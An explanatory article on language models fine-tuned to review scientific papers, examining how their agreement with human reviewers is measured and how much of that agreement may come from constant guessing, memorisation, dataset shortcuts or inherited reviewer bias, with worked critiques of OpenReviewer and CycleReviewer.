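# Automated peer review by fine-tuned language models: agreement with experts, memorisation and inherited bias

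## Peer reviews as training data, and how agreement is measured

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Since about 2021, research groups have trained language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to do part of this work. The model takes a paper and produces a written review, a score, or a forecast of whether the paper will be accepted. Such a *trained reviewer* is an existing language model that has undergone *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of one task, here past reviews, ratings or decisions. A *prompted model* is a general-purpose language model asked for a review without further training on reviews. Much of the recent evidence concerns prompted models, and a result for one kind need not hold for the other.

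The usual argument for either kind is that its verdicts agree with those of human experts. That agreement can have several causes, and experts agree only weakly with each other, so the agreement score needs some interpretation.

### From submission to training example

Most of the training data comes from machine learning, above all from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the few venues that publish the whole review process, including reviews of rejected papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes that process. Three to five reviewers, most often four, read each submission. Each reviewer writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, states their own confidence, and gives an overall *rating*. The authors answer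 the reviews in a rebuttal, often with a revised paper, and reviewers can discuss the answers and change their ratings. A senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews against each other in a meta-review, and the conference issues its *decision* to accept or reject the paper. ICLR accepted a little under a third of submissions in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, three quarters of ratings did not change after the rebuttal, and nearly all of the others rose.

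Programs can download the records from OpenReview, the website that hosts them. Kargaran and colleagues collected 7,405 papers with 28,028 reviews for 2024, and 11,672 papers with 46,748 reviews for 2025. Turning these records into training examples takes little work. A paper with four reviews gives four pairs, each with the paper's text as input and one review, including its rating, as the desired output. The paper's text can also be paired with its average rating or with the decision.

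The pairs are imperfect training data. OpenReview displays only the final version of a review, so if a reviewer changed a rating after the rebuttal, the original is not shown. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, found that the anonymous PDFs most consistently available date from the end of the rebuttal and can contain the authors' revisions. A model may therefore train on a review that criticises an omission that has already been corrected in the stored paper. Rating scales have also changed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, lists a ten-point scale at ICLR for 2017 to 2019 and for 2021, four permitted values in 2020, and six from 2022 to 2025; for 2027 the conference uses 1 to 4. Most other large conferences publish few of the papers they reject, which limits what a model can learn from their data.

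### Ways of training

The most direct method teaches the model to write reviews. Fine-tuning shows the model a paper followed by its human review, and adjusts the model's parameters to make each successive word of the review more probable. The rating is part of the text, so the model learns to produce that too. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the systems built this way. OpenReviewer is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Reviewer2 uses one fine-tuned model to list the aspects that a review of the paper should cover, and another to write the review from that list. This training rewards resemblance to human reviews in every respect, including their stock phrases and usual severity. The rating has little influence on training because it is only a few characters among hundreds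 of words.

Training on ratings turns reviewing into predicting a number. Score prediction was already common before 2023, when models could not yet write a credible review of a whole manuscript. Automated research systems have since started using it too. CycleReviewer, which was trained to match human scores, grades manuscripts written by a companion model, CycleResearcher, which then trains on those grades.

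A model can also train on decisions alone. PaperScorer reads a paper and answers with one word, Accept or Reject. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the developers can read off a graded score as well as a verdict:

p(accept) = P("Accept") / (P("Accept") + P("Reject"))

Reinforcement learning works without a human review to copy. The model writes several answers for the same paper, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on what the rule rewards. Remor, a system in the survey by Wu and colleagues, is rewarded for criticism, relevance and suggestions that authors can act on, but not for reaching the right verdict. In the reinforcement-learning variant of PaperScorer, 80% of the reward depends on predicting the right decision and 20% on giving the answer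 in the required format, so none of it depends on whether the reasoning is right.

### Four measures on six papers

Studies of these systems measure agreement in different ways. Suppose a conference rates six papers from 1 to 10 and accepts the top two. Three models rate the same papers, and a model's rating of 6 or more counts as a vote to accept.

| Paper | Mean human rating | Decision | Constant | Generous | Scrambled |
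|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | accept | 5.5 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | accept | 5.5 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 6 | reject | 5.5 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 5 | reject | 5.5 | 7 | 3 |
| E | 4 | reject | 5.5 | 6 | 4 |
| F | 3 | reject | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the difference between the model's rating and the human one. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's coefficient) measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the papers. A value of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the model classifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties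 counting half.

| Measure | Constant | Generous | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| Rank correlation | undefined | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Plain accuracy | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Constant has the smallest error of the three but does not distinguish between papers. Its plain accuracy is still respectable because it rejects everything and the conference rejects most papers. Generous has the largest error but orders the papers perfectly, and raising its acceptance threshold from 6 to 9 would make every decision correct. Scrambled gets every decision right but ranks the rejected papers in exactly the reverse order.

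Real studies run into the same problems. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) asked five prompted models to review 984 papers from the review system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which scores papers from 1 to 5. Answering 2.5 every time gives a mean absolute error of 0.64, and none of the five models got below 0.70. Yet GPT-5.4, with its best prompt, reached a correlation of 0.276 with the human scores, while the constant answer has no correlation with them. The 0.276 compares each model rating with the closest human rating, which inflates the figure. Konan and colleagues report a real counterpart to Generous, though a severe one. A prompted GPT-5.5 agent ranked ICLR papers with an AUC of 0.667, but its accuracy was only 55.3% because it accepted 10% of a test set in which half the papers were accepts.

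Mean absolute error also depends on the rating scale. An error of one point matters more on a four-point scale than on a ten-point scale, so figures from different years of the same conference may not be comparable if the scale changed.

### How far human reviewers agree

The most direct evidence comes from NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which has twice sent a share of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), according to Huang. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers in a larger repeat in 2021.

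Most of the 77% agreement between the two committees came from 580 papers that were rejected by both or withdrawn. Of 882 papers, one committee accepted 206 and the other 195, but both accepted only 99, so each left out about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees accepting the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, and careful reading by two full committees reduced that to 23%. The 23% figure understates the disagreement because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew, which could not receive conflicting decisions. Huang puts the disagreement over the other 764 at 26.6%.

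Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, human reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Different people reviewed the two papers in each pair, so differences in strictness lower this figure somewhat.

Most studies instead report correlations, either Spearman's, which compares ranks, or Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves. The published values range widely. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of reviewers at ICLR 2026. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared one reviewer with the average of the other two on 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027.

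| Correlation | What it compares | Where | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Two reviewers, 60 papers | ICLR 2026, before rebuttal | Baumann and colleagues |
| 0.18 | Two reviewers, all papers | ICLR 2026, before rebuttal | Baumann and colleagues |
| 0.20 | One reviewer and the mean of two others | ICLR 2027, before rebuttal | Guo |
| 0.31 | Reviewers of the same paper | ACL 2025 | Hatzel and colleagues |
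| 0.41 | Two reviewers | ICLR 2025 | Jiang and Ng, cited by Guo |
| 0.55 | Scores after calibration | NeurIPS 2014 | earlier analysis, cited by Hatzel and colleagues |
| 0.59 | Mean scores of two committees | NeurIPS 2021 | Huang |

Much of the spread is arithmetic. Averaging several reviewers cancels part of their individual noise, so averages correlate better than single ratings do. If two single reviewers correlate at r, two committees of k reviewers each should correlate at

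R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the Spearman–Brown formula. Huang runs it backwards on the committee figure of 0.586 and gets 0.26 for a single reviewer if each committee had four members, or 0.32 if it had three. The same reasoning applies to Guo's 0.20, where one side of the comparison is an average of two people. A correlation of about 0.15 between single reviewers would produce it, which puts ICLR 2027 level with ICLR 2026.

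Agreement also depends on when the ratings were recorded. The low ICLR figures use ratings from before the rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average gap between reviewers' ratings shrinks by 9–10% after the rebuttal, once reviewers have read each other's reviews. The 0.41 for ICLR 2025 probably rests on final ratings, since OpenReview shows no others for that year. Some of that higher agreement comes from reviewers moving toward one another rather than from independent judgement.

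Calibration, which was used to get the 0.55, removes the effect of some reviewers being stricter than others. Coarse scales do the reverse because they leave reviewers little room to rank papers. At ICLR 2027, 57.5% of all initial ratings were a 2 out of 4. Some of the figures are also unreliable. The ACL value is the average of 0.21 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones, and the figure for rejected papers is based on only 26 papers. The 0.18 is based on 112,180 pairs of reviews, too many to plausibly exclude the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated, so it doesn't measure agreement between human reviewers alone.

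A model's correlation with reviewers can be judged only against a human correlation measured the same way. A model scored against the mean of three reviewers has an easier target than a human scored against one colleague. A fair test holds out one human reviewer and compares both that reviewer's scores and the model's with those of the remaining reviewers.

Average human ratings predict ICLR 2026 decisions with an AUC of 0.822 on the 8,015 papers for which Baumann and colleagues had both human and AI-generated reviews. Huang's model of the decision, which uses final ratings from ICLR 2017 to 2025, reaches an AUC of 0.933. But area chairs read those ratings before deciding, so human reviewers influence the decisions their ratings are used to predict, which gives them an advantage over a model that sees only the paper.

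### The accuracy ceiling

If a second committee would have decided many papers differently, no one can predict every decision from the papers alone. Konan and colleagues estimate how accurately a perfect reader could predict decisions. They assume that each paper has its own probability p of being accepted by any committee, independently of what other committees decide.

Two facts about NeurIPS 2021 then constrain how p is spread over papers. The acceptance rate of about 26% fixes the average, E[p] = 0.26. Two committees disagree when one accepts and the other rejects, which can happen in two ways, so the 23% disagreement gives E[2p(1 − p)] = 0.23. From these,

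E[p²] = (2 × 0.26 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.145

and the variance of p is 0.145 − 0.26² ≈ 0.077.

A mean and a variance determine one Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Here it is Beta(0.39, 1.10), which is highest near zero and falls toward one. Many papers have almost no chance, a few are close to certain, and a good many lie in between.

A perfect reader would know each paper's probability of acceptance, p, and predict acceptance whenever p exceeded one half. Each prediction would be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, which gives an average accuracy of 83.3% over all papers. Predicting rejection for every paper would be right 74% of the time.

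Many studies test on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, where predicting rejection for every paper is 50% accurate. Accepted papers are more common in these test sets than at the conference, so the best rule is to predict acceptance whenever p exceeds 0.26. This rule correctly classifies about 83% of accepted papers and 78% of rejected ones, for a maximum accuracy of 80.2% on a balanced test set.

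Konan and colleagues call this a soft reference point, and it is less precise than its decimal place suggests. The 23% disagreement rate includes withdrawn papers. Repeating the calculation with Huang's figures for decided papers, 26.2% acceptance and 26.6% disagreement, lowers the ceiling to roughly 81%, or 76% on a balanced test. Sampling error alone gives the 26.6% figure a range of 23.6% to 29.8%. The Beta distribution is used for convenience, and many other distributions have the same mean and variance. The experiment also took place at NeurIPS 2021, while most reviewer models are trained on ICLR data. Huang's simulations put disagreement at ICLR between 20% and 25%, but the same method underestimates the NeurIPS 2021 figure when tested with four reviewers per committee. These data support only a rough estimate of the ceiling on a balanced test, somewhere in the high seventies.

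The ceiling also applies only to a model that judges a paper on its merits, since one with access to the committee's decision can score 100%.

### Four sources of agreement

A model's verdicts can match human ones because the model detects the same problems in the paper itself that the reviewers detected, such as a flawed proof or a missing comparison. Agreement of this kind should carry over to papers the model has never seen, including those written after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which nothing published is in its original training data. It should weaken only gradually at other venues, as standards differ, and should stay below the ceiling.

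*Memorisation* means using stored information about a particular paper, its reviews or its decision instead of judging the text. It is a concern with ICLR because the records that supply the training examples are also on the public web, where general-purpose models get their training text. A model that relies on memory should do very well on old and famous papers, possibly scoring above the ceiling, but no better than chance on papers decided after its training cutoff.

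A dataset can also contain *shortcuts*, features that predict the label without bearing on quality. Konan and colleagues found one in the test data for The AI Scientist, an automated research system from Sakana AI. All of the accepted papers showed their authors' names, but only 0.6% of the rejected ones did, because the accepted papers were final published versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. A model could score almost perfectly on this data by checking for names. Testing on new papers does not reveal a shortcut if they were collected in the same way. The names shortcut would fail at a conference that used the model to judge new submissions, because they would all be anonymous.

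Habits copied from reviewers are the hardest to separate from judgement. If reviewers at a conference favour fashionable topics or polished English, a model trained on their reviews can acquire the same preference, an *inherited bias*. This bias raises agreement on unseen papers from that conference, because next year's reviewers will probably share it. Lower agreement at a venue with other habits would hint at inherited bias, but differing standards could also cause it. A clearer test changes the suspected feature, such as the author's name or the prose style, without changing the science, and checks whether the rating changes.

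## OpenReviewer: a small model trained on 79,000 conference reviews

OpenReviewer is the simplest kind of trained reviewer, a single small model fine-tuned in one stage, only on what reviewers had written. In *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) offer it to authors who want criticism before they submit a paper, and say it should not replace human review. They also report that its reviews align considerably better with human experts' reviews than those of much larger prompted models do.

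### From 141,000 reviews to a model

Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from OpenReview, covering ICLR and NeurIPS from 2022 onward. They took the earliest available PDF of each paper to avoid later revisions. When a venue no longer offered the anonymous submission, they used a copy with the authors' names. They list this as a possible information leak. If the named copies belong mostly to accepted papers, a model could treat the presence of names as a sign of acceptance, as it could in the test data for The AI Scientist.

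Marker, an open-source program, then converted the PDFs to text, including equations and tables. Idahl and Ahmadi dropped the appendices, kept the reference lists, and removed the longest and shortest 1% of papers and reviews.

The filter that removed the most reviews was based on reviewers' stated confidence. Idahl and Ahmadi kept only reviews whose stated confidence was roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain" or higher, which is 4 on ICLR's five-point scale. This left about 79,000 reviews from confident, though not necessarily accurate, reviewers. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) ran OpenReviewer on 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. The model gave a confidence of 4 or 5 in 99.9% of its reviews, whereas human reviewers chose 3 or lower in 42% of theirs. Żurawicki and colleagues describe the model as overconfident despite its specialised training,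 but that training is probably the cause, because the filter had removed the less confident reviews.

Idahl and Ahmadi started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can take in about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a whole paper. They added instructions based on ICLR's 2024 reviewer guide and the venue's review form to the usual pairing of a paper with one human review. They used full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 8 billion parameters, whereas methods that need less computation adjust a small add-on. The model went through the data three times in batches of 64 reviews, or about 3,700 updates. Training took 34 hours on 64 Nvidia A100 processors.

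### The test on 400 papers

Idahl and Ahmadi held out 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 for testing. OpenReviewer and four prompted models each reviewed every paper once, using the same instructions. Idahl and Ahmadi then converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Matches at least one human rating | Mean absolute error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 14.0% | 2.95 | 8.1 |
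| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 11.5% | 3.03 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 15.5% | 2.77 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 23.8% | 2.34 | 7.7 |
| OpenReviewer | 55.5% | 0.96 | 5.4 |
| Human reviewers | – | – | 5.4 |

OpenReviewer's error, measured against each paper's average human rating, is less than half of GPT-4o's, and its average rating equals the human average. GPT-4o and the other prompted models rated papers far too generously, which Idahl and Ahmadi give as the reason for their larger error.

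### What a constant answer would score

Idahl and Ahmadi did not compare their model with a constant answer. The calculation here is an original one from their published averages.

They give the human ratings a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Suppose the average ratings of the 400 papers follow a roughly normal distribution with those values, and a program answers 5.4 every time without reading anything. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, so the expected error is

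1.2 × 0.80 = 0.96

which is exactly OpenReviewer's error. The table does not specify whether 1.2 is the spread of paper averages or of single ratings. If it describes single ratings, the averages are less spread out and the constant answer does even better.

The reported error therefore shows that fine-tuning corrected the level of the ratings, but it is not enough to show that the model can tell good papers from bad ones.

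It does not show the opposite either. OpenReviewer's ratings varied, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and its errors had a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.85. The mean squared error is then 0.96² + 0.85² ≈ 1.64. When two sets of ratings have the same average, their mean squared difference also depends on their correlation r:

1.64 = 1.1² + 1.2² − 2r(1.1 × 1.2)

If 1.2 is the spread of paper averages, this gives r ≈ 0.38, or between 0.32 and 0.43 allowing for rounding in the published figures. So the model probably picks up something about the papers. Mean absolute error shows little of this, because even a model that made the best possible use of a correlation of 0.38 would only lower its error from 0.96 to about 0.89.

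The same arithmetic makes the comparison with GPT-4o less impressive. Subtracting 2.3 points from every GPT-4o rating would bring its average to the human level and its error to about 1.0. The implied correlation for GPT-4o is 0.27, but because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.5. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures which of the two models ranked the papers better.

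### Matching one of several reviewers

The 55.5% match rate has a similar weakness. A rating counts as a match if it equals any of the human ratings, so matching gets easier as reviewers disagree more. One paper in Idahl and Ahmadi's appendix received a 3, two 6s and an 8 from its reviewers. OpenReviewer gave it a 6 and GPT-4o an 8, which both count as matches, as would a 3. Reviewers often disagree like this, as shown by the weak correlations Baumann and colleagues found at ICLR 2026.

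Always giving the same rating would also do well on this measure. In the sample that Żurawicki and colleagues used, 28.4% of human ratings were a 6. If four reviewers rated independently at that rate, always answering 6 would match at least one of them in 1 − 0.716⁴ = 74% of cases. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers of the same paper are not fully independent and some papers have only three, but could easily equal or exceed 55.5%. GPT-4o scored low mostly because it tended to answer around 8, a rating that humans gave only about 10% of the time.

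### The comparison judged by GPT-4o

Idahl and Ahmadi also compared the written reviews by giving GPT-4o a paper's human reviews and two generated ones, and asking which generated review aligned better with the human reviews. OpenReviewer won 60% of comparisons against GPT-4o and 76% against Llama-3.1-70B. Its win rates against the other two models fell between these.

GPT-4o was thus both the judge and one of the models being compared. A preference for its own writing would have worked against OpenReviewer, so it can't explain the 60%. The instructions are a bigger problem, because they told the judge to compare the numerical ratings as well as the text. This gave an advantage to a model whose ratings were closer to human levels, regardless of its arguments. In the one judgement that Idahl and Ahmadi print in full, the first reason for preferring OpenReviewer is that its scores for soundness,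 presentation and contribution match those of most of the experts. It is unknown how much of the win rate would remain without the ratings.

The judge also could not reward a correct criticism that the human reviewers had missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals, notes that the OpenReviewer evaluation treats human reviews as the target and scores whole reviews, not single comments. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that they assume similarity to human reviews means quality, and that this may not always hold.

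### Whether it tells good papers from bad

Idahl and Ahmadi don't report a rank correlation with the average human rating, or AUC or balanced accuracy on the decisions, any of which would answer the question directly. For comparison, Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found a rank correlation of 0.445 between a single human reviewer's rating at ICLR 2025 and the average of the others. *DeepReview* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 for another trained reviewer, DeepReviewer, at ICLR 2024 and 2025. The later benchmarks that retested OpenReviewer also left these measures out, but two of them used measures close to these.

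*Re2* (2025), which introduces a large dataset of papers as originally submitted, tested OpenReviewer on accept and reject decisions. It was right 59.8% of the time, slightly below the 60.2% for accepting every paper, but this comparison understates its ability to identify papers that should be rejected. OpenReviewer accepted 53.6% of the papers that the venues accepted, and 70.9% of its acceptances were correct. It must therefore have rejected 67–69% of the papers that the venues rejected, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60–61%. That is better than guessing, but far below the rough ceiling in the high seventies. Some of the test papers may also have been in OpenReviewer's training data.

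Żurawicki and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They calculated it for the human reviewers of each paper, then recalculated it with a model added to the panel. If the model rates papers as another human reviewer would, alpha should stay about the same.

| Papers | Humans only | With a constant answer (calculated) | With OpenReviewer | With GPT-5 |
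|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2021–2025 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| NeurIPS 2021–2025 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| NeurIPS 2025 only | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The constant-answer column is also an original calculation. It assumes four human reviewers per paper, an evenly spaced scale, and a fifth reviewer who always gives the average human rating. The mean squared difference, in units of the variance of human ratings, is 2(1 − α) between two human reviewers of the same paper, 1 between a human and the constant, and 1.6 between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Six of the ten reviewer pairs on each panel are between two humans and four are between a human and the constant, so the new alpha is 1 − (1.2(1 − α) + 0.4)/1.6.

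Over the five years, OpenReviewer's performance is closer to that of an additional human reviewer than to that of a constant answer, which fits the correlation of about 0.38 implied by the original test. But much of this sample comes from the years that supplied its training data. At NeurIPS 2025, which took place after the model's release, OpenReviewer did hardly better than the constant. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because the result rests on 100 papers and the conference had just switched from a ten-point to a six-point scale. The 2021 papers are evidence against memorisation, since they were not in the fine-tuning data either and OpenReviewer lowered alpha only from 0.37 to 0.33 at ICLR and from 0.26 to 0.25 at NeurIPS. However, Llama's training data could have included web pages about those papers.

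Żurawicki and colleagues had each model rate the papers under two differently worded prompts, and report that only GPT-5's two sets of ratings agreed much better than chance. OpenReviewer's overall mix of ratings was almost the same under both prompts. If its ratings of individual papers really changed that much with the wording, they should not agree with human reviewers as well as the table indicates.

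GPT-5 had no training on reviews beyond any in its general training data, yet it agreed with the human panels better than OpenReviewer did. But OpenReviewer came closer to matching how often human reviewers gave each rating. The differences from the human shares, summed over the ten ratings, came to 10 percentage points for OpenReviewer and 21 for GPT-5.

### The retest against untrained models

*Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what the training changed. It presents a benchmark of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and reports results for OpenReviewer, the 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer, and Llama models of the same sizes without review training.

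The evaluation measured rating error and also how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each model found. Qwen3-235B, a language model, split every review into single points and judged whether a model's point and a human's made the same claim. Loosely related points did not count as a match. Weakness recall is the share of the weaknesses listed by a human reviewer that the model also named, calculated for each reviewer separately, with the highest value kept. Precision is the share of the weaknesses listed by the model that at least one human also raised.

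| Model | Rating error | Weakness recall | Weakness precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 2.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| OpenReviewer (8B) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 2.32 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CycleReviewer (70B) | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

OpenReviewer's rating error was about a third of the untrained model's, but its recall of weaknesses was only three points higher, and CycleReviewer's recall rose by only four. Li and colleagues conclude that training captures the preferences of human experts, especially in criticism, but gains this small only weakly support that conclusion. The two prompted models at the bottom of the table found more than twice as many of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. They also raised more points that no reviewer had made, which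 lowers precision whether or not those points were valid.

Training had a clearer effect on the kinds of criticism the models made. Li and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into eight categories, such as novelty, experiments and clarity, and measured how far each model's distribution across them was from that of human reviewers. Training reduced this distance from 0.30 to 0.16 for OpenReviewer and from 0.38 to 0.09 for CycleReviewer. The trained models had learned what reviewers usually criticise, but they were little better at identifying the specific weaknesses that reviewers found in a given paper.

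In an example from *ActReview* (2026), OpenReviewer criticised a paper about hate-speech detection for its limited contribution and for lacking a thorough comparison with existing methods. *ActReview* calls these points generic because they named no concrete missing experiment. This is one case, chosen by the developers of a competing system, but it fits the recall figures. Żurawicki and colleagues, using a different matching procedure, report a much higher weakness recall of 0.73 for OpenReviewer and 0.93 for GPT-5. The absolute values therefore depend heavily on the method, but the order of the two models stays the same.

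The low rating error in this benchmark, like the original one, should be compared with the error from a constant rating. Of the human ratings in the test set, 44% are a 6 and 26% are a 5. Always answering 6 would give an error of about 0.97 at most, which would achieve most of the improvement from 2.51 to 0.86. Li and colleagues warn that a model can fit such clustered scores without reviewing well. Prompted models that found more of the weaknesses identified by human reviewers tended to have lower rating errors, with a correlation of −0.78. OpenReviewer is an exception, with one of the lowest errors in the benchmark but also one of the lowest recalls.

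Two features of the design favour the trained models. Of the 1,000 papers, 531 come from conference years that OpenReviewer's training data covers, so the model may have trained on the reviews it had to match, and Li and colleagues do not give separate results for newer papers. The trained models also kept their original prompts, while the Llama models received a common one. Llama and Qwen models gave mostly ratings from 8 to 10 under a neutral prompt and lower ratings under a stricter one, so part of the difference in rating error may come from the prompt. All of these results concern machine-learning papers, and trained reviewers are less accurate in other fields.

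### Generosity was a feature of the 2024 models

The finding that prompted models are too generous comes from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and it held for other models of that period. In *Re2*, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B accepted every paper without fine-tuning. Konan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models without fine-tuning accepted 97–99% of papers.

A model that scored papers too generously could still rank them to some extent. Huang and Zhou gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, only the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of scores. Its ratings were 2.13 points too high on average, and it rejected just 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, but its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.42. On all 11,513 scored submissions, most of them closer together in quality, the correlation was about 0.20. Moving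 the acceptance threshold so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised its chance-corrected agreement with reviewers (Cohen's kappa) from 0.004 to 0.112, without any training. This was still far below the 0.341 reached by a single human reviewer.

By 2025 the ratings given by prompted models had shifted. GPT-5's ratings in the *PRAIB* sample were close to the human distribution, and some newer prompted models are harsher than human reviewers.

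## CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer: models trained to imitate a review panel

CycleReviewer (2024) and DeepReviewer (2025) are trained to write the output of a whole panel, with several reviews followed by a senior reviewer's verdict, whereas OpenReviewer writes a single review. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that CycleReviewer predicts ratings more accurately than individual human reviewers do.

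### How CycleReviewer simulates a panel

Review-5k, the dataset behind CycleReviewer, contains 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 and more than 16,000 reviews. Weng and colleagues used a paper's LaTeX source (its typesetting code) if they could get it from the preprint server arXiv, and otherwise converted the PDF to text. They held out 782 papers for testing. The model comes in versions with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters, and the largest is based on Mistral-Large-2.

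CycleReviewer writes its reviews of a paper in order, from the harshest to the most favourable. A simulated senior reviewer then sums up and recommends a decision, and the model's score is the average of the overall ratings. Weng and colleagues ordered the reviews this way so that they would cover a range of opinion. But the format produces part of that range, because the model conditions each review on the earlier ones and has learned that ratings rise along the sequence. Disagreement within the simulated panel is therefore weak evidence of how uncertain the verdict is.

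### The claim to beat human reviewers

Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so Weng and colleagues used reviewers' ratings as a stand-in. For each paper, they picked one reviewer at random and averaged the ratings of the others. They then measured how far the chosen reviewer's rating and the model's score were from that average, using mean squared error, which squares each distance before averaging and so gives large misses more weight.

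| Reviewer | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 1.16 | 2.34 | 75.4% |
| CycleReviewer (123B) | 0.92 | 1.43 | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 1.34 | 3.02 | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2.24 | 6.61 | 52.6% |

Weng and colleagues claim that CycleReviewer's absolute error is 26.89% lower than a human reviewer's and its squared error 48.77% lower, but neither figure matches their table. The table gives absolute errors of 1.16 for the human reviewer and 0.92 for CycleReviewer, which is a 20.7% reduction, and squared errors of 2.34 and 1.43, which is a 38.9% reduction. Rounding in the published errors cannot explain the differences.

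They also defend the stand-in mathematically. Noise in the target adds the same amount to both ratings' squared errors, so the rating with the smaller error is also closer, on average, to the paper's true quality. The argument is sound, but a rating can be closer on average without containing any information about the paper.

### What a constant guess would score

This example is an original calculation and does not come from *CycleResearcher*. Suppose a rating is the sum of the paper's quality, which is the same for all its reviewers, and noise, which is independent for each reviewer. If a single rating has variance 1, the correlation ρ between two reviewers is the variance due to quality, and 1 − ρ is the variance due to noise. Weng and colleagues describe Review-5k as having three reviews per paper, so the target is the average of the other two reviewers' ratings.

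Subtracting the target from one reviewer's rating removes the quality and leaves only noise:

squared error of one reviewer = (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)/2

A program that gives every paper the average rating adds no noise of its own but misses all differences in quality:

squared error of the constant = ρ + (1 − ρ)/2

If reviewers correlate at 0.2, the reviewer's squared error is 1.2 and the constant's is 0.6. Mean absolute error is roughly proportional to the square root of squared error, so the constant's absolute error is about 29% lower than the reviewer's (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). The table lists the reduction for other correlations and for a target made of three other reviewers.

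| Correlation between reviewers | Constant guess, two others | Constant guess, three others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% lower | 34% lower |
| 0.3 | 21% lower | 24% lower |
| 0.4 | 12% lower | 13% lower |
| 0.5 | equal | equal |

The dataset's totals give an average of about 3.2 reviews per paper, so the first column fits better. A judge who knew each paper's quality exactly would have an error 42% lower than a single reviewer's when the target is the average of two other reviewers' scores, and 50% lower when it is the average of three. These percentages are the same whatever the correlation.

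A constant guess would match CycleReviewer's 20.7% reduction in error if reviewers' scores correlated at 0.31, or at 0.34 if the target included three other reviewers. Reviewers at ICLR 2024 probably agreed about that well or slightly better. Żurawicki and colleagues found an alpha of 0.34 for ICLR 2021–2025, and Jiang and Ng found a correlation of 0.41 for ICLR 2025. At those values, the constant guess's error would be 11–20% below a single reviewer's. Beating individual reviewers on this measure therefore takes little or no ability to judge papers. The comparison also favours the model because its score averages several simulated ratings, while the human's is a single rating.

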